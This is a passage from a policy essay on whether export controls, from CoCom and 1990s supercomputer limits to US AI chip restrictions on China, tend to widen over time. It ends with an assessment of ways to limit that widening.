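Clinton (1999), in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, argued that business computers had become commodities, with 5 million sales expected the next year, and that the old limits would soon hurt American exports without making anyone safer. He ordered a review every six months. The August 2000 increase followed from that policy, according to *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) by the Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed BIS). The Commerce Department's stated principle was to set limits "just above" the performance that buyers of concern could get from non-American sources. The House Select Committee proposed a similar principle for AI chips in 2025.

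Buyers had also found that they could get around the limit by linking cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that did the work of a restricted one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that such clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000, and called the control system ineffective. GAO wanted a panel of experts to look for a better system. Three weeks later, Clinton announced a new limit of 85,000 MTOPS.

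Chinese buyers use much the same workaround when they order many weak AI chips in place of a few powerful ones. BIS tried to prevent this in 2023 with its performance density limits, whereas in 2001 the government stopped restricting what buyers could already get through the workaround. Officials who discover a workaround still have to decide whether to extend the rule or abandon it.

#### Was the loosening justified?

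GAO thought the government had not justified the 2002 increase. The government had argued that ten companies would soon be selling computers near the new limit, but GAO contacted all ten and found only one that was. Defense officials conceded that the limit was based on the market and their view of what they could control, not on what an adversary could do with such a computer. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Under the July 1999 limits, a Chinese or Russian military buyer did not need a license for a computer like those used to design the Joint Strike Fighter, which required 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS.

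The government's claim that such computers were available worldwide was partly circular, because much of the supply abroad was American. Johnson found that subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the market abroad and had to follow American rules, so computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to China or Russia from foreign suppliers. Clusters are better evidence that the limits had stopped working, although they were harder to run than a single machine.

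After unlicensed American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress tried to slow the loosening of controls. A 1997 law made exporters notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to this group of countries, and gave officials ten days to object. The President had to justify each change in the limits to Congress, and the notification threshold could not rise until a waiting period, initially six months, had passed. Presidents of both parties still raised the license limits five more times by January 2002.

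The United States was also less strict than its allies, the reverse of its position on chips. It adopted the 190,000 MTOPS limit while other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, were still at 28,000. They agreed to the higher figure in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the matching change to the American control list a year later. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the bureau replaced MTOPS with a measure based on floating-point arithmetic, the kind used in scientific calculations, and it raised the limit again under that measure in 2011.

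### Iraq and the nuclear dual-use list

In June 1990, while CoCom was cutting its control list, the American company Consarc was about to ship high-temperature furnaces to Iraq that could have helped a nuclear weapons program. The Commerce Department had told Consarc, apparently by mistake, that it needed no license. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, the State Department alerted customs officers, who held the shipment until the White House stopped it. On 1 July, CoCom removed such furnaces from the list altogether. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against weapons proliferation, says that almost all of the thirty categories CoCom deleted had uses in making nuclear weapons or long-range missiles.

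After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret uranium enrichment program that relied heavily on imported industrial goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, had until then mainly controlled equipment made specially for nuclear use. In 1992 its members adopted a second list for dual-use goods, including precision machine tools and high-strength materials. They agreed not to supply these for nuclear weapons or for nuclear plants outside international inspection.

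In this case, a workaround clearly led to wider controls. Controls also shrank less in the early 1990s than the CoCom cuts suggest, because some of the goods that members freed for sale to Eastern Europe soon needed a license again for a different reason. But the nuclear list was meant to stop a particular use, not to serve as a general embargo, so suppliers could still sell a machine tool to a car factory, even in a country that worried them, if they believed the factory would keep it. A government that wants to hold back a rival's whole technology base has less reason to allow such a sale.

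### What growth and retreat had in common

Each expansion followed an event that made the target look more dangerous: the Korean War, the invasion of Afghanistan or the discoveries in Iraq. The expansions lasted longer when the other suppliers were also alarmed or, as in 1950, depended on American aid. The pipeline sanctions met neither condition and ended within a year.

A fading threat helped bring about the cuts of 1954 and 1990, but controls could loosen without one. Washington raised its computer limits while it still classed China and Russia as countries of concern. Each time controls were loosened, the goods had become easier to get or more profitable to sell, and someone who wanted to sell them had influence over the rule. European governments had that influence in CoCom, and the computer industry had it in Washington, where a letter from its lobby group prompted the 2002 increase.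 Regular reviews gave both groups a chance to argue for looser controls.

The chip controls mainly target China, which is far more important to the suppliers than the Soviet Union was. According to Lind and Mastanduno, trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each new restriction therefore costs the suppliers more, and China can retaliate in ways that Moscow could not.

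The supply chains are also longer. A milling machine went from one manufacturer to one shipyard, but an AI processor may involve an American designer, a Taiwanese foundry, a Korean memory maker and a data center in Malaysia, nearly all of them private companies. At each stage, a buyer can look for a gap in the controls and BIS can add a rule.

CoCom's members adopted restrictions together through a committee in Paris, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments followed the American equipment rules months later. But CoCom's consensus rule also let reluctant allies block new restrictions, and they have no such veto over BIS. The computer industry's best argument against controls is also weaker today. The industry persuaded officials to raise earlier limits by pointing out that China could get the same performance elsewhere, but it can't argue this if the controls keep good chips scarce in China.

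## Whether widening is inherent to technology denial

CoCom's lists and the old computer limits shrank as well as grew, so export controls do not have to expand for as long as they exist. A narrower claim could still be true: that a government has to keep widening its rules for as long as it tries to deny a rival a technology. The argument goes like this:

1. Any line between restricted and permitted goods leaves some permitted substitute.
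2. The buyers and their suppliers gain by using it.
3. The government notices, and still wants to deny the technology.
4. Extending the rule costs the government less than giving up.
5. The controls therefore widen until their cost, or a bargain with the rival, stops them.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a government can also tolerate a workaround. The argument needs another premise, that the workaround is too large to tolerate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tolerated workarounds several times, for example by leaving the oldest high-bandwidth memory on sale. After the October 2022 rule, a commenter warned BIS that Americans could give up their citizenship to work for Chinese chipmakers, and called this "a very clear loophole". BIS replied that it had no authority over immigration, and advised anyone considering this not to assume they could return to the United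 States.

### How well the premises hold

Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, quoted in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), says that every attempt at exclusion "inevitably leaves gaps and loopholes". This is almost true by definition of any rule that permits some trade, but legal substitutes vary in how much they weaken the rule. The H800 and H20 were both legal substitutes for the H100, but the H800 had all of the H100's computing power for AI and the H20 had 15 percent of it, so only the H800 came close to defeating the rule's purpose.

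Sellers clearly gain from workarounds. Buyers usually do too, though Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and held up the H200, so a country subject to controls does not always buy the chips it still can. The gain also depends on penalties, which a government can raise without widening the controls. *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) is a discussion of the December 2024 rules in which Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, called for billion-dollar fines like those the US Treasury has imposed for sanctions violations. Such fines might well deter smuggling and false statements about end use, but they could not have deterred Nvidia from selling the H800, which was legal.

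The government is slow to notice workarounds, and often learns of them from outsiders. TechInsights found the TSMC die in Huawei's processor, and SemiAnalysis reported the bridge between SMIC's fabs. The government can also be slow to act once it knows about a workaround. After the first round of controls, a commenter told BIS that Chinese users could run their work on computers abroad. In October 2023 BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked the public for ideas, but it took another three years to restrict such rentals. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the eventual rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. A draft was already circulating in August, three months before Huang resigned, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the content.

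The most important premise is that widening a rule is easier for the government than abandoning it. Widening appears to add little administrative work. BIS estimated that its October 2023 chip rule would bring in about 200 extra license applications a year, plus 3,000 notifications for less powerful chips, and GAO later counted only 66 of those notifications in about a year. Companies and allied countries bear most of the burden. Abandoning a rule embarrasses officials who have described the threat as grave. This was roughly the balance until January 2025. After that, China restricted rare earths, American car factories ran short of magnets, and widening a rule had consequences that directly affected the White House.

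### Repair, extension and drift

Controls can widen in three ways, and the argument above explains only one of them. A *repair* keeps the aim of the existing rule and closes a new route to the same capability. An *extension* serves a larger aim. *Drift* happens without a new rule, because a fixed threshold catches more products as chips improve.

| Provision | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: definition of a supercomputer | Drift | Faster chips bring smaller data centers under it |
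| October 2022: 16/14-nanometre limit for advanced logic | Drift | The process becomes more ordinary every year |
| October 2023: performance density | Repair | Buyers could have combined many small chips |
| October 2023: license for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Repair | Chinese companies were buying chips through them |
| December 2024: high-bandwidth memory | Repair | Huawei was importing memory for its own AI processors |
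| December 2024: foreign-made tools containing a single chip made with US equipment | Repair | Suppliers were shipping tools from outside the United States |
| January 2025: presumption for foundries | Repair | A customer had apparently ordered dies for Huawei |
| January 2025: higher cell limit for advanced memory | Extension | It reached fabs that earlier rules had left alone |
| January 2025: AI model weights | Extension | It covered models as well as the hardware |
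| April 2025: letter on the H20 | Disputed | It covered a chip suited mainly to running models |
| September 2025: Affiliates Rule | Repair | Listed companies could trade through unlisted subsidiaries |
| November 2026: limit on data centers | Repair, likely to drift | Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy |

Most of these provisions are repairs, but another selection would give different proportions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has an incentive to present any widening as a repair, because it can then rely on the justification for the original rule. In the November 2026 rule, BIS called its data center control "a logical extension of existing controls". The control is better described as a repair, since the existing rules already required a license to sell the same companies chips for use abroad.

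The December 2024 change to the definition of advanced memory also repaired a gap in the earlier rule. BIS presented the change as a precaution against future workarounds, but Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a guest in Welch and Schneider's discussion, said one was already in use. According to Patel, the Chinese memory maker CXMT had got around the old limit of 18 nanometres by relabeling its 17-nanometre process as 18.5 nanometres.

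The definition of a supercomputer shows how far drift can go. At the peak speeds in Nvidia's specifications, the number of chips needed to reach its limit of 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) at 64 bits is:

- A100: 100,000 ÷ 19.5 teraflops = about 5,130 chips
- H100: 100,000 ÷ 67 teraflops = about 1,490 chips

The definition of a supercomputer stayed the same, but the smallest system it covered shrank by 70 percent, to the size of an ordinary commercial AI cluster. One commenter complained that the license requirement for supercomputers could block the sale of a standard laptop used in one. BIS saw the problem in 2023 and asked the public whether the definition would increasingly cover commercial data centers.

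But drift is not automatic. Nvidia's newer B200 trades some 64-bit speed for faster AI calculations, so a system would need 2,500 to 2,700 of them to reach the same limit. Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit performance, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

BIS exempted gaming cards in 2023 to try to keep the controls from gradually reaching more consumer products, but it capped the exemption at a fixed TPP of 4,800. The best gaming card of the time, Nvidia's RTX 4090, was already over the cap, and *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) lists it among the restricted products. Newer versions of slower cards will also exceed the cap as their performance improves.

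*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a fixed threshold can also become too loose. If developers learn to train a given model with half the computing power, a limit on computing power restrains them half as much. The same threshold can therefore burden people who buy gaming cards and fail to stop an AI company, which gives officials a reason to lower it and industry a reason to ask them to raise it.

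### Compromise, a moving aim and eroding chokepoints

In Welch and Schneider's discussion, Gregory Allen of CSIS blamed the gaps in the controls on how officials write the rules. Several US departments, American companies and allied governments all had to accept the text. This led to more than 200 pages of regulation and about one update a year, while Chinese buyers and their suppliers looked for loopholes constantly. The speakers named several gaps within hours of getting the rules. One was the omission of CXMT from the Entity List, even though it was Applied Materials' largest Chinese customer and China's best hope of making its own high-bandwidth memory.

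Patel's best example concerned when BIS adds fabs to the Entity List. When the Financial Times asked how many fabs were still missing from the list, a US official would say only that the controls focused on advanced chip production. But a fab buys its equipment long before it makes any chips. Patel noted that TSMC would buy most of the equipment for its 2-nanometre process in 2025, for chips due in 2026. If BIS waits until a plant produces advanced chips, it will list the plant after most of the tools have arrived. Waiting leads to further rounds of controls whatever the policy's aim, and BIS could choose to list plants earlier.

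However, compromise can't be the whole explanation. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, so it did not come out of the usual process. The rule still let Chinese companies rent chips in the United States and did not make clear whose use counts towards the limit. Any denial policy that depends on Dutch and Japanese machines also involves some compromise. Schneider answered that the United States could simply have threatened foreign suppliers with fines and delisting from American stock exchanges. Perhaps it could have, but it would have needed the Dutch and Japanese governments' help to check what their companies were shipping.

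Industry critics think the aim itself grew. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, makes this case most fully in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He argues that the government never clearly defined "advanced" technology, and that it changed its criteria in October 2023 and again in April 2025, when it restricted a chip suited to inference. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* describes companies' confusion after Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the aim of the chip controls was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models". In the first rule, the government had mostly discussed weapons and surveillance.

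Triolo's example from October 2023 is weak. The H800 was nearly as good for training as the chip BIS had banned, so restricting it was clearly a repair. The H20 letter is better evidence, but whether it was a repair or an extension depends on how one states the aim. It was an extension if BIS wanted to limit large training runs, but a repair if BIS wanted to limit frontier AI, because developers had begun to use inference to build their best models. If the aim is Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", nearly every widening is a repair. Sullivan announced that aim before the first rule came out, but this is still the most persuasive part of the critics' case, because officials pursuing an aim with no upper limit can never say the controls are wide enough.

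Triolo also objects that 16/14 nanometres was not advanced even in 2022, when leading companies were making chips at 7 and 5 nanometres. That is true, but a limit set at the industry's frontier would have done little to hold China back.

In his Stimson Center analysis, Ansgar Baums argues that chokepoints erode because denial rewards whoever replaces the missing product. China set up a chip investment fund of roughly $20 billion in 2014, but the results were unimpressive, partly because its chipmakers and phone companies preferred better and cheaper foreign goods. The controls took that choice away and gave local suppliers customers they could not have won otherwise. A government that sees replacements coming may then restrict what the new suppliers need, as BIS did with components for Chinese toolmakers.

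But erosion should eventually make controls narrower. BIS said in 2023 that it meant its list-based controls for "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself, and that it would adjust them as this changed. Once China makes a product well, a control on it mainly reduces American companies' sales. China has not reached that point with the most important items. Baums cited reports from August 2023 that a new Huawei processor, presumably the Ascend 910B, matched the A100. TechInsights opened a 910B a year later and found that its logic die was made in Taiwan.

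### Could the repairs run out?

A controlled chip has a limited number of good substitutes, so successive repairs to the rules can eventually cover them. The best chip that Nvidia could freely sell in China had a TPP of 15,832 after the first round of controls and 2,368 (the H20) after the second. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that the October 2023 definition "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", and that smuggling therefore replaced legal circumvention. This seems right for training chips, but it leaves out how useful the H20 was for inference.

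*Whack-a-Chip* predicts the opposite. If Washington closes the remaining hardware loopholes, Chinese companies will use whatever chips are still below the threshold, and the cycle will continue. The two views are partly compatible, because each round left a worse legal chip while better software let developers do more with it. Whether the cycle continues depends on whether software improves faster than the legal chips get worse. From the H800 to the H20, the hardware clearly lost more than software could quickly make up.

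Closing one route sends buyers to another, but there are few routes. A company that needs AI processors can buy them, make them, have a foundry make them or rent them. By November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written controls for all four. The main routes left are smuggling, renting inside the United States and replacing American technology altogether, and a wider export rule can do little about any of these. Repairs to the rules may therefore become rarer even if the controls fail. Some will also become less visible, because BIS can now extend the chip license requirement to another country if the commerce secretary designates it after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

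A better first rule would have avoided some rounds of widening. If BIS had left out the transfer rate in 2022 and had controlled high-bandwidth memory at the same time, Nvidia could not have sold the A800 and H800 in China, and Huawei could not have legally built up most of its stockpile. Neither change would have affected much ordinary trade. A much broader rule might not have lasted. The AI Diffusion Rule was the broadest, and BIS abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. BIS had conceded in 2023 that focused controls can be more complicated than a ban on trade with a whole country, but it chose them to spare civilian business.

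The loosening of 2025 and 2026 shows that widening can stop before the substitutes run out. In 2024 The Wire China published the view that controls on China had "reached a point of no return". By the end of 2025, Trump had agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China. The prediction has held up much better for chipmaking equipment, its main subject, because BIS has kept the equipment controls of December 2024.

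### Necessary, likely or avoidable

Technology denial does not logically require ever wider rules, so widening is not inherent to it in that sense. A government can tolerate a leak, run out of useful ways to fix its rules, or change its mind, and the United States has done at least two of these.

It could also mean that denial has a strong tendency to widen. The evidence supports this when the aim has no upper limit, the technology improves quickly, many private companies profit from supplying the rival, and someone other than the government pays for each extension. All four conditions held between 2022 and January 2025. The tendency weakens without them. Computers improved just as quickly in the 1990s, but officials relaxed the export limits on them because they accepted that there was little point in restricting what buyers could get anyway.

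Alternatively, the widening could be a result of how officials wrote these particular rules. Choices such as the transfer rate limit, the late control on memory and the practice of listing subsidiaries one at a time explain much of it, but not all. Nvidia would still have designed chips to fit any rule that allowed some trade, however well written, and BIS would have had to decide whether to accept them.

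### Ways to limit widening

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends reviewing thresholds at least once a year. American law already requires officials to evaluate the effect of export controls on US technological leadership "on an ongoing basis". The results depend on what reviewers are asked to assess. BIS promised to check whether updates would make its controls "more effective", and reviewers with that goal will mostly find gaps to close. President Clinton ordered reviews of computer limits that considered which computers had become commodities, and those reviews led to higher limits.

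Triolo wants regular reviews with a standing panel of industry experts, and would start by redefining "advanced" as Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman processors and chips made at 3 or 2 nanometres. That would remove controls on the B200 and the tools for making 5-nanometre chips, giving up most of what the controls now deny. A formula that tied the thresholds to the performance of the best US chips could loosen the controls more gradually. In 2023 the lowest threshold for large data center chips was a TPP of 2,400, or 15 percent of the H100's. The same share of the GB300's 60,000 would be about 9,100, which would allow the sale of a chip almost four times as powerful as the H20. The relative gap would stay the same, but China's absolute computing power would grow faster.

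Buyers who know the timetable can also stock up before controls take effect. BIS argued that even a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese fabs acquire key tools.

So far BIS has mostly put expiry dates on permissions. A temporary license issued in 2023 let foreign-owned factories in China and other countries of concern keep assembling and testing controlled chips for use elsewhere, but only until the end of 2025. The controls themselves had no end date. If they did, officials would have to defend each one periodically or let it lapse, so rules that nobody still believed in would end. But lobbyists and Beijing could time their pressure to each expiry date. Expiry dates suit controls on chips better than controls on machines, since a fab could use a lapse of a few months to buy equipment that lasts for decades.

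Quantity limits let small purchases through, so BIS has less need to decide exactly which chips are dangerous. The AI Diffusion Rule capped exports to whole countries, the H200 policy caps exports at half of a chip's American sales, and the newest rule caps the computing power that a data center can provide to Chinese companies. Under such limits, the rival still gets some computing power, and someone has to track how much. Buyers can divide orders among front companies, and a cap measured in TPP allows fewer chips with each generation.

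A presumption like the one in the foundry rule reduces the need for later revisions because it is broad from the start, but it burdens innocent chip designers. Some revisions are still needed because the ways of overcoming the presumption also set boundaries, and BIS had to narrow them after 22 months.

The US could enforce its existing rules more strictly without changing them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume that someone can check how a buyer uses a chip, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted users from getting the same computing power through the cloud, but do not provide the means. Stronger enforcement therefore requires inspectors and the cooperation of countries like Malaysia. Triolo would reduce the work by ignoring the smuggling of older chips, including the H200, which is still one of the best processors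 that Chinese developers can get. Enforcement can replace rules aimed at smuggling, such as license requirements for more countries, but not rules aimed at lawful sales, such as those of the H20.

In 2023, BIS asked for designs that would limit how chips work together. In its example, up to 256 AI processors could exchange data freely with one another but only at 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside the group. BIS could exempt such chips from the license requirement because nobody could easily link thousands of them to train a large model. This is one of the few proposals that would narrow the controls without changing their original aim. It would give up control over inference, since 256 processors are more than enough to run most trained models, and it would depend on a technical limit that chip owners would have a strong incentive to disable.
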